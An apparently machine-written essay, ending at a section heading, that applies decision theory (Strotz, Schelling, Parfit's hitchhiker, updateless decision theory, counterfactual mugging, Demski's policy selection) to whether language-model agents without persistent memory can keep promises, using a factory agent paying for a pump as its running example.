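# Precommitment and dynamic consistency in language-model agents without persistent memory

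## Plans, promises and the language-model call

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to choose its next action, such as sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. The model is a neural network that has learned from examples to continue text. An agent's work often runs over days, and then it involves promises. For example, an agent that buys parts for a factory might ask a supplier on Monday to ship a pump before payment, and write that it will pay 1,000 dollars on delivery. The supplier ships the pump. When a delivery notice arrives on Thursday, the program runs the model again, and the output of that run determines whether the supplier gets paid.

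Unlike a human buyer, who would remember promising, the agent starts Thursday's run with no memory of Monday's. The promise affects its answer only if the program includes a record of it in the text the model reads. Even then, the model works out its answer afresh, and the pump is already in the warehouse. There are two plausible views on whether such an agent can commit itself to anything. On one view, the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) are the same on both days, so the model's response to a delivery notice was set before anyone ordered a pump, and the agent has in effect chosen its policy in advance. On the other view, Thursday's text contains news that Monday's did not, and a system that chooses based on what it reads can drop any plan when it reads something new. Both views describe the machine correctly but differ over what it takes to have a plan and keep it, a problem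 economists and philosophers had worked on for decades before language models existed.

### What outlasts a call

A *call* is one run of the model on one context, and it ends when the model returns its output. The *context* is all the text that the model reads in that run: instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tools, and any stored notes that the program has put there. Mathematically a call is a function. Fixed weights and a context *c* go in, and a probability distribution over outputs comes out. The model builds the distribution piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, is therefore a product:

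P(*y* | *c*) = p(*y*₁ | *c*) × p(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The model uses the same weights to compute the probability of each token in a call. It has a memory of sorts within the call, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

An agent usually needs many model calls to finish a task. When the model requests a tool, its output ends there. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A task that uses twenty tools one after another therefore takes twenty-one calls, even if a person watching sees one continuous piece of work.

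The weights, saved text and changes to the world all persist after a language-model call ends. The call uses the weights without altering them. Saved text, such as a transcript or a file of notes, affects a later call only if the program places it in that call's context. Changes to the world, such as a sent email or a payment from an account, have effects whether or not anyone reports them, but information about them reaches a later call only as text, when a tool reports them.

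The internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes to produce each token, do not last. Providers often cache them to avoid processing the same text twice, but the text and the weights fully determine what the cache holds. Many chat interfaces also discard the hidden reasoning that the model writes before its visible answer once the turn ends. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems keep an identity over time, describes what remains as staged continuity, in which the system carries text forward or retrieves notes but no lasting state constrains what it generates. An *agent without persistent memory* is one in which information passes from one call to the next only through the context.

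### Dynamic consistency and precommitment

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, when a situation it foresaw arises, it does what its earlier plan prescribed. If the pump arrives broken and Monday's plan made no provision for that, refusing to pay doesn't violate the plan. The troubling case is when everything goes as expected and the agent still departs from its plan.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this case is normal for a large class of people. He imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. At date τ she values a consumption path C(t) by the integral of λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t], where u is her satisfaction at each moment and λ is a weight that depends on how far that moment is from τ. As the present date moves forward, the weight on each future date changes. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering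 will confirm her original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning that she discounts all future dates at one constant rate.

Suppose a person can take a reward of 10 on day ten or a reward of 15 on day eleven. She gives a reward today a weight of 1, a reward tomorrow 0.6, a reward ten days away 0.30 and a reward eleven days away 0.28. On day zero, the later reward is worth 4.2 to her and the earlier one 3.0, so she plans to wait. On day ten, the earlier reward is worth 10 and the later one 9, so she takes the earlier one, even though she has learned nothing new. If each day of delay instead cut the weight by a tenth, the later reward would stay ahead by the same ratio throughout.

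Economists use the term more broadly than this. Shefrin (2025) applies "dynamically inconsistent" both to procrastinators and to people who make contingency plans about risks, then change their minds as the contingencies play out. The pump is an example of the second kind. Between Monday and Thursday the model's context changes, and with it the position from which the model chooses, but its weights do not shift with the date as Strotz's λ does.

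Strotz argued that a person who foresees her own inconsistency can either plan only what she will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning, or *precommit* by taking a step now that makes the later choice certain or hard to change. His examples include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own decision to take his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People who do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise will give something up to keep their options open. Agent designers face the same problem, because a commitment that keeps an agent from giving in to temptation can also keep it from changing its plan for good reasons.

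Strotz's consumer binds herself to constrain her own later choices. In the same year, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) analyzed binding oneself as a way to influence someone else, through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than 16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him and won't believe the claim alone. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any price above 16,000 would now leave him more than 1,000 dollars worse off than not buying, which makes his claim true. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before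 he wrote the essay.

Schelling attached two conditions to commitment, and both apply fully to software. The other party must be able to see the commitment, or the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing. The third party who holds the buyer to the commitment must also be hard to reach. Otherwise, the seller in the example could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and would simply be negotiating with him instead of the buyer.

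### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit involves both purposes of binding. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she will go to a cash machine on arrival and pay 1,000. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether a passenger is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing 1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she is safely in the city.

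The two standard theories of rational choice both imply that the agent should refuse to pay once she is in the city. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The theories differ in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a visible 1,000. A CDT agent takes the visible money too, because taking it cannot change what is in the box, while an EDT agent leaves it, because leaving it is a sign that the box is full. In the city, the agent already knows that she has arrived, so paying is not evidence about whether she gets there. Paying also causes nothing good, and learning that she had paid would mean learning that she was 1,000 poorer.

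The same refusal leaves the passenger much worse off in expectation when it is evaluated in the desert, before the rescue. Suppose the driver rescues only passengers she predicts will pay, and her predictions are right with probability *p* for payers and refusers alike. If rescue is worth *V* and the payment is *c*, a passenger who will pay expects *p*(*V* − *c*) and one who will refuse expects (1 − *p*)*V*. With *V* = 1,000,000, *c* = 1,000 and 99% accuracy, the payer expects 989,010 and the refuser 10,000. The payer does better whenever *p* exceeds *V*/(2*V* − *c*), which is about 50.03% with these figures, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance.

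A passenger who would gain 1,000 by refusing to pay in the city would, in the desert, have badly wanted to be unable to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted, which saves the trouble of arranging a binding commitment. Their theory belongs to a family that favors *updateless* choice, in which an agent picks each act by its place in the policy that was best before she observed anything. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency and hold that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and just as rational to refuse afterwards if one did not. Causal decision theorists usually defend their view, in discussing Newcomb's problem, by arguing that a predictor can always set up a situation that rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares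 answer that the predictor's reward depends only on what an agent will do, however she reasons.

That answer is fair, but it leaves open whether "rational" describes single acts or the dispositions behind them. A supplier does not need to resolve this question, because he only needs to know what the agent will do on Thursday.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A passenger can relate in three ways to the self who will arrive in the city. *Naive* choice means adopting the plan that looks best now and expecting to follow it, but planning again later from wherever one is then, as Strotz's spendthrift does. *Sophisticated* choice, which Strotz called consistent planning, means predicting what one's later self will do and picking the best plan that self will carry out. *Resolute* choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, means adopting a plan and following it because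 one adopted it, even when a fresh look would favor something else.

The results depend on what exactly the driver is good at. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her as a detector of lies, and the calculation above made her a predictor of payment. For most passengers the difference is immaterial. For a naive one it is the whole story, as the expected values at 99% accuracy show:

| Passenger | Driver detects lies | Driver predicts payment |
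|---|---|---|
| Naive | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind herself | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolute | 989,010 | 989,010 |

The naive passenger sincerely means to pay, so she passes the lie detector test, but she then keeps her money. A language model that writes "I will pay on delivery" may well be in the same position. It produces the sentence from Monday's context and can do so without predicting what the same model would output on Thursday. Showing that the promise was sincere would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the model will pay.

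The sophisticated passenger foresees that she will refuse to pay, so she cannot honestly promise to. Because foresight alone does not remove the problem, a device that bound her to pay would be worth up to 979,010 to her. This gives sophisticated agents a reason to precommit.

Defenders of resolute choice consider it a great merit that it needs no precommitment device. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier hold that rationality consists in following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and that this procedure sometimes forbids the act that would serve them best at the moment. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard test of this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day.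 You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will either be in your account or not by the afternoon. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to drink. Many philosophers reject the view because of that conclusion.

Michael Bratman defends a milder form of resoluteness, which asks the agent to consider how she will see things once the plan is over and to avoid changes she will regret. This works well for temptation, since someone who raids her pension savings month after month will be sorry at sixty-five. But it seems to do less for promises. A passenger who keeps the 1,000 she promised the driver, or a buyer who keeps the pump without paying for it, may have nothing to regret except on moral grounds.

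A model without persistent memory faces a further difficulty. McClennen's agent sticks to a plan because it is hers, but Thursday's call adopted no plan. At most it can read that an earlier call did, and it must then weigh that record against everything else in the context. Reconsidering a decision when one could simply carry it out is *re-deliberation*, and such a model does this by default at every call that bears on the promise.

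### A removed option, a disposition and a promise

Writers on this subject use "commitment" for at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *removed option* is one the agent can no longer take, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer for the Sirens even though he still wanted to. The factory's equivalent would be an account that releases 1,000 dollars to the supplier as soon as the courier scans the parcel, with no further action by the agent. A penalty leaves the option available but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a pension scheme that charges its members for early withdrawal, so that they can still withdraw early but on worse terms. The distinction matters for a language-model agent because an automatic payment goes through whatever Thursday's call outputs,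 whereas a penalty works only if Thursday's context mentions it and the model's output is sensitive to it.

A *settled disposition* is a fact about how an agent will behave. If a model outputs a payment with probability 0.999 whenever its context shows goods received and a bill outstanding, it is committed in this sense, even if nobody has bound it and it has never promised anything. This kind of commitment matters to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case. Its weakness is that the other party can't observe a disposition directly, as they could a bet with a third party, so they have to predict it or infer it from a track record.

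A *spoken promise* is a string of words. By itself it is what game theorists call cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone accepts "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, a buyer who says "16,000 dollars, cross my heart" wins the negotiation, unless the seller has already said "19,000, cross my heart." Elsewhere, the words bind the speaker only if backing down has consequences, such as a visible loss of reputation.

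These three senses correspond fairly well to the things that outlast a call. Removed options are changes to the world, dispositions are mostly in the weights, and promises are saved text. The match is not exact, because instructions at the start of a context also shape the model's dispositions within it. It still helps identify where to look when someone claims that an agent has committed itself. If the only trace of the commitment is a sentence in Monday's transcript, its effect on Thursday's call depends on how the model treats that sentence, and it has no effect if the program leaves the transcript out.

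### Are there continuous agents to be bound?

All of this assumes that the same agent makes the plan and later keeps or breaks it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that language-model agents satisfy this assumption. They argue that an agent in the normal sense must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through time, persist from one session to another, and behave consistently with its own description. Four properties of the underlying models undermine this. The models are stateless, meaning that they keep no record from one interaction to the next. They are stochastic, so the same query can produce different answers. Small changes of wording can greatly change their output. They also receive everything as language, including the description of the agent itself, which makes it hard to say where the agent stops and its environment starts.

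A language model will not recall promises made in an earlier exchange unless the user reinserts that exchange. A memory module does not solve this, because "memory is just another form of context." The program retrieves some text and the model reads it with the rest of its input, but the output can still depart from the record. If someone has shortened or reworded the history, earlier decisions may be lost or reversed, so any persistence depends on whoever selects and edits the text. Perrier and Bennett conjecture that the problem is permanent, because the flexibility that makes the models useful also makes them unstable. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a related paper on measuring this instability, contrasts language models with older software agents, which move from one internal state to the next by well-defined rules.

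The point about curation is sound and applies to every device that relies on stored notes. The larger claim proves less about commitment than it might seem to, because language models are not unique in lacking continuity. Strotz already described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared that person to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the income of an estate and each year the eldest dies. The brothers have a commitment problem because no single chooser continues from year to year, and they can deal with it with an irrevocable trust.

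A stateless system can also be consistent. A pocket calculator keeps nothing from one sum to the next, yet it gives the same answer to the same sum every time. A model that outputs a payment whenever its context contains an unpaid bill would be perfectly consistent about bills, and would need no memory beyond the bill. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that weights preserve information much as memory does. They grant that weights retain information, but reply that nobody can yet say exactly where in the network a given memory lies, and that the output can be unreliable. These difficulties give a supplier good reason to want evidence that the model is disposed to pay, but they are no reason to think it cannot have that disposition.

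Randomness and sensitivity to wording are the more serious objections because their effects compound across calls. Suppose a task takes fifty calls, and at each one the agent reconsiders its promise and keeps it with probability 0.99, independently of the other calls. It will then keep the promise through all fifty calls in about 61% of cases, or about 95% if the probability per call is 0.999. Perrier and Bennett offer no measurements, and the studies of prompt sensitivity they cite date from 2021 to 2024, so we can't tell from their paper which figure is closer to the truth for a current model. They concede that how much the defects matter is largely an empirical question.

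## Whether fixed weights amount to a policy chosen in advance

A supplier who wonders whether a factory's agent is disposed to pay him could in principle find out by running the same model, if he has access to it. On Monday he can write a mock delivery notice, put it into a context like the one he expects on Thursday, and read the output. The test works because the weights will be the same on both days. They define a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each output for every possible context. Whether anyone chose that policy in advance, in a sense that would help the agent keep a promise, depends on what choosing a policy involves.

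### Updateless and updateful choice

Let *w* be one of the ways the world might be, and let P(*w*) be the probability that an agent gives it before observing anything. An *updateless* agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π)

The sum runs over all the possible worlds, and U(*w*, π) is the value of the outcome when the world is *w* and the agent follows π. The winner is the *ex ante optimal policy*. Whatever context then turns up, the agent does what that policy prescribes for it. An *updateful* agent waits until it has read its context *c*, and then picks the act *a* that maximises

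Σ P(*w* | *c*) × U(*w*, *a*)

Here P(*w* | *c*) is the probability of *w* given *c*, so any world the context rules out has probability zero. The usual forms of causal and evidential decision theory are updateful.

The updateless rule goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai considered a decision algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all of an AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output. For each possible output, S works out what would happen if it returned that output on input X, including how anything else that computes the same function would behave. If a predictor has run a copy of S on X, for example, the copy's output would be the same. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. S never revises the probabilities of the worlds it might be in. It can ignore a world in which it never receives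 X only if nothing in that world depends on what it would have returned on X.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out two versions of the theory. In UDT1, the original, the algorithm compares outputs for the input it has received. In UDT1.1 it compares whole mappings *f* from inputs to outputs, by the formula

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where *E* is a complete history of how the world's programs run and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements *f*. Dai made the change because, as *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on the theory, quotes him, he had found an apparent counterexample to his assumption that optimizing each local act would optimize the global strategy. To see how the assumption can fail, suppose a program starts two calls at once, labels them 1 and 2, and needs them to search different warehouses. Nothing about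 the label "1" favors either warehouse, so a call that considers only its own input has nothing to go on. A mapping that sends call 1 north and call 2 south solves the problem. The updateless formula given above is a compact form of UDT1.1.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai applied his rule to a problem posted on the same forum earlier that year, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for 100 dollars. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

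Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, paying only loses her 100. An updateless agent still pays, because she continues to give the heads outcome half the weight. An updateful agent gives it no weight and refuses. Nesov points out that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 if she refused, but here the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

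The same arithmetic applies to a model whose outputs vary. Suppose the model pays with probability *q* when told that the coin fell tails, and Omega predicts its choice by running it once on that message. The policy then has an expected value of 4,950*q* dollars, so each percentage point increase in *q* adds 49.50 dollars.

In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it fallen the other way. A payer is certain to end up with $9,900 and a refuser with nothing, even though, when Omega asks, the payment itself would still cause no benefit. This makes it harder to maintain many people's first reaction to the original problem, that the payer has simply lost $100.

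The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case supports the opposite view. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version in which you must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take some hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing it. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box even when a bomb is visible carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box makes the cleaning nearly certain. An agent who accepts that tiny risk to avoid the cleaning must therefore take the left-hand box even when she can see the bomb in it.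 Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, calls what the theory recommends in such cases insane. The essay responds by distinguishing the act that is rational now from the commitment it would have been good to make earlier, and it accepts that honoring the commitment may be irrational when the time comes.

An agent can refuse to pay Omega without being dynamically inconsistent. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes CDT and EDT as inconsistent because both refuse when asked, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. But a sophisticated chooser foresees her refusal and never plans to pay, so when the coin falls tails she follows her plan. Her expected payoff is still 4,950 lower than the payer's.

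### The case for calling a frozen model updateless

McAllister's second algorithm compares all the mappings before any input arrives and selects the best one, *f*\*. McAllister notes that it doesn't need to calculate expected utility again as long as it stores this choice. It then returns *f*\*(X) for each input X. Someone who saw only this later stage would see a fixed function from inputs to outputs. A model with frozen weights is also a fixed function, from inputs to probabilities of outputs.

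Responding to news is compatible with the view that a model's fixed weights are a policy chosen in advance. If the best policy is to press the red button on a red light and the blue button on a blue one, updateless and updateful agents press the same buttons. They differ only in that news never changes the updateless agent's view of which responses to news are best. Similarly, nothing a model reads in deployment alters its weights. A human passenger who promised to pay a driver for a ride to the city may reconsider the whole bargain on arrival. A model may also reason that it might as well keep the money, but its weights had already determined how probable that reasoning was in that context, so on this view its re-deliberation is part of carrying out the policy.

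Omega's decision depends only on the model's outputs, so a model that would pay on tails collects on heads, whatever process inside the network produces the payment.

I think the reasonable response to this case, from a reader who has followed it so far, is that it proves too much.

The same description fits a ten-line program that takes in a message, works out the probability of each world given that message, and returns the act with the highest expected value. Its code never changes, whatever it reads, and it always refuses to pay Omega. An updateful rule written into fixed code or fixed weights is therefore also a fixed policy. Policies of paying and refusing are equally fixed, but paying has an expected value of 4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero. Being fixed hurts the refuser because it makes the refusal easy to predict.

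### Three claims that fixed weights run together

Someone who says that a frozen model has chosen its policy in advance may be making any of three claims, some of which can be true without the others. They may mean that the model's mapping from contexts to outputs is fixed, that something selected the mapping for its ex ante value, or that the reasoning inside each call is updateless.

The mapping is fixed as long as the weights and sampling settings don't change. The same is true of the ten-line program, so a fixed mapping is not evidence of how the model treats Omega.

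Whether weights were selected for ex ante value depends on how they were produced. A process could select weights for their average performance across many situations and still produce a model that reasons updatefully, if nobody in those situations predicted the model's behavior. Conversely, a model might learn to reason as Dai recommends because its training text discussed counterfactual mugging, even if no process checked whether reasoning that way improves results.

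*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence for the claim about reasoning, which concerns what happens within a call. The study covered 1,004 decisions and 141,377 sentences of written reasoning. It estimated the agent's preferred act at successive points in each text and located the point after which the preference no longer changed. Before that point, the preference switched 6.0 times on average, and 68% of sentences described the state of the world, compared with 29% afterwards. In the shortest quarter of the texts, the agents typically settled about a third of the way through, and in the longest quarter they settled after 60% of the text.

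This looks more like working out what is best now than retrieving a stored answer. But this resemblance doesn't settle the matter, because an updateless agent must also read the situation to know which part of its policy applies, and written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the act. A better test would use cases like Nesov's, where the two rules lead to different acts.

### Who chose, and from what prior

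McAllister's algorithm needs a set of mappings to compare, a utility function, and probabilities for what will happen. The rough counterparts in training are the mappings that the network can implement, the training score, and the mix of examples. But pretraining scores the network on predicting the next token of existing text, and later stages score its outputs on human ratings or on success at tasks. None of these scores measures how much a factory gains from being disposed to pay for pumps. Even where the score does reward good outcomes, reinforcement-style training tends towards CDT-like behavior in Newcomb-like problems, according to a comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*.

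Training also never compares whole mappings context by context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts a thousand tokens long, and training covers a tiny share of them. The model's response to Thursday's delivery notice is mostly a by-product of what it learned from other texts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the situations that might arise, and no earlier self foresaw the delivery notice. The essay on commitment makes a similar point about people. It treats their dispositions and rules as imperfect approximations to an ideal that would work out, in each situation, which precommitment would have been best.

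The developer comes closest to choosing a policy in advance, because she acts before the observations arrive. If she expects predictors to examine the weights, even a strict causal decision theorist has reason to build a model that pays Omega, because the weights she releases affect what the predictors find. A commenter under Dai's post proposed that the agent itself should return whatever its creator would have entered for that input in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory, which fits because the proposal makes the agent's choice depend on its creator's values and prior.

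Whether paying Omega is the better policy depends on the prior probability of meeting an agent that rewards refusal. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed such an agent, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game, paying has an expected value of 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and refusing has an expected value of 10,000*p* dollars, so refusing is better once *p* exceeds about 33%.

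Like those readers, a language-model agent has only text as evidence that Omega is honest. If a fraction *g* of such requests are genuine, an agent that pays loses 100 per request and gains an average of 10,000*g* per request in the heads worlds, so paying is the better policy only if more than one request in a hundred is genuine. A developer who expects millions of users, some of them swindlers, may estimate *g* to be far below that threshold, while a factory that deals with one known counterparty may estimate it to be far above.

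A model that tried to reason updatelessly within a call would therefore have to choose whose prior to use. It can't use its own beliefs from before it read the context, because the call has no such moment. It could try to reconstruct Monday's position from the transcript, or the developer's position from general knowledge, but these may lead to different acts.

### Where the two rules agree

In a large class of ordinary decisions, none of this makes any difference. Suppose the payoff depends only on the world and on the act that the agent takes there. Sorting the worlds by the context *c* that each one produces gives

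Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π(*c*)) = Σ P(*c*) × [Σ P(*w* | *c*) × U(*w*, π(*c*))]

The sum on the left is over worlds. The outer sum on the right is over contexts, and the sum in brackets is over worlds given one context. The act that the policy prescribes for a context appears only in that context's bracket, so the agent can maximise the total by maximising each bracket separately. An updateful agent that reads *c* maximises the bracket for *c*.

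Suppose four pumps in five work. Accepting a working pump gains the factory 500, accepting a faulty one loses it 1,000, and sending a pump back costs nothing. An inspection report is right nine times in ten. Judged before the report arrives, the four possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accept after any report | 200 |
| Accept only after a good report | 340 |
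| Accept only after a bad report | −140 |
| Always send the pump back | 0 |

After reading a good report, an updateful agent gives the pump a 97.3% chance of working and values acceptance at about 459, so she accepts. After a bad report, she puts the chance at 30.8% and the value of acceptance at about −538, so she sends the pump back. These choices follow the best policy, even though she never compared policies.

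Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores best on average if it reports the share of red balls among those left. In his sample run, the first two balls are red, and the reported probability goes from 0.5 to 0.444 to 0.375. Bayesian updating would give the same probabilities, though the algorithm never updates.

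For a task of several steps, the agent must also remember what it has seen and done, keep the same values throughout, and take account of what it will do later. If it then plans backwards from the last step, the plan that looks best at the start will still look best at every later point that it allowed for. As a simple instance, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that an agent earns the highest expected total reward of any policy in its task if it revises its beliefs after every act and reward and then takes the act that looks best at that moment. The agent can ignore the future in this task because both available acts leave the same expected future reward.

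Where the result's conditions hold, a Thursday call that re-deliberates in full will do what Monday's best plan prescribed, so a binding device would add nothing.

### What breaks the agreement

Choosing the best act separately for each situation can fail to produce the best policy when payoffs depend on the policy itself. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails. The act for tails therefore affects both payoffs, and choosing it to maximise the payoff on tails can lower the payoff on heads. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, and so does the pump sale if the supplier ships only when a trial run of the model pays.

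Such cases can arise without a trial run or an unusually accurate predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which Bob only needs to know how players like Alice behave. Alice gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it and something by hiding it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she holds a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Similarly, an agent that tells suppliers its budget whenever the budget is low reveals that its budget is high when it stays silent.

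A fixed policy can also be exploited. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which proposes computing the best policy for decisions that an agent faces repeatedly, warns that an agent with a frozen policy stops learning, and that people who often deal with it could learn how it decides and take advantage. For example, a supplier who finds that the factory's agent pays on any delivery notice can send an empty box and still be paid.

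The agreement also fails when the agent updates badly. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), language models played games with hidden information and stated their beliefs as they played. Their stated beliefs closed at most 29% of the gap between a uniform guess and the correct Bayesian probabilities, and did worse than a benchmark that never updates. The models came from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, so stronger systems may do better. At some points in the games, the models also acted the same way regardless of the state of play. An updateless agent in Dai's sense uses information whenever the best policy does, so this behavior isn't updatelessness.

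If the model reads a good report on Thursday but still gives the pump only a 60% chance of working, it estimates that accepting the pump is worth −100 and returns it. Carrying out a plan made on Monday would have been better, even with no predictor involved. This is a separate reason for precommitment, but a limited one, because the same model made Monday's plan and had to judge then what a good report would mean.

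Shifting values have a similar effect. Strotz's consumer changes her plan without learning anything new, because the relative importance she gives to future dates shifts as time passes. A changed instruction in the context can likewise shift a model's priorities and change its plan.

Missing recall also means that choosing one act at a time no longer reliably leads to the best policy. If two points in a task produce identical contexts, the policy must treat them alike, so the payoff in a single world depends twice on how the policy responds to that context.

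### How much to settle in advance

When others respond to its policy, an agent benefits from fixing its responses before it learns more, but it gives up any improvements it would have made by learning. In a comment on Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Martín Soto argues that no general rule avoids this trade-off, and that the right balance depends on the prior.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but anyone who knows this can go straight and win. Suppose instead that she commits to going straight, believing there is a probability *q* that the other driver has done the same and that he will otherwise swerve. Committing then has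 an expected value of 1 − 11*q*. If she waits, she swerves for a committed driver and both swerve otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of −*q*. Committing looks better whenever *q* is below 10%. If both drivers estimate *q* at 5%, they will both commit and crash.

Each driver also has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, since finding out might make her swerve. Thinking hard about the other driver can have the same effect. The same problem can arise with mathematical facts. If Omega uses the parity of the trillionth digit of pi as its coin, an agent that has already computed the digit may see no reason to pay, although knowing the digit is useful for other purposes.

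Some defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because she responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted, and so it can't hurt her. Soto accepts this description but worries that the earlier self must decide which later acts may depend on which information, and may decide badly because she knows so little.

Others propose that agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. Agents would then no longer be afraid to think, but they would lose to Omega when a mathematical fact decides the coin toss. The rule also works less well if other agents don't follow it. Another proposal, for games of Chicken, is to go straight against a committed bully just often enough that he regrets committing. This may deter him, but only if he expects it and hasn't adopted a still tougher policy of his own. The problem may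 also lie in games with several players, which no theory of individual choice can fully solve. Soto largely agrees, and accepts that practical remedies may work well for the agents that exist today.

Demski's proposal makes the trade-off adjustable. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of the full running time *n*. It then uses the resulting beliefs to select a policy, a program that takes the later, better beliefs as input and returns an act. If the digit of pi is too hard to compute by time *f*(*n*), the agent comes to select a policy of paying Omega. The method also helps when a predictor has less computing power than the agent, as long as the agent selects its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the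 selection.

Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. If *f* grows slowly, the agent can cooperate in more problems like Omega's, but it acts on its ignorant early beliefs for longer. The method also fails on Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. For any *f* that keeps growing, the agent eventually finds a proof that crossing is bad, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment.

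In the comments, Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier stage could choose how to use the early one. Soto replies that adding stages gives more protection against harmful information but also leads to more silly decisions by the earliest stage. Demski would rather follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He says an AI that is too updateless could hand control to entities we don't think exist, while one that is not updateless enough could miss chances to cooperate.

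A buyer's agent does something similar on a small scale when Monday's call writes a note telling Thursday's call to accept and pay for the pump if the report is good. Monday's call has less information, but it chooses how Thursday's call should use what arrives later. In Demski's scheme, however, the later stage runs the program that the early stage selected. Thursday's call receives the note as part of its context, and the weights determine whether it follows the note.

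## What training selects when outcomes depend on the policy

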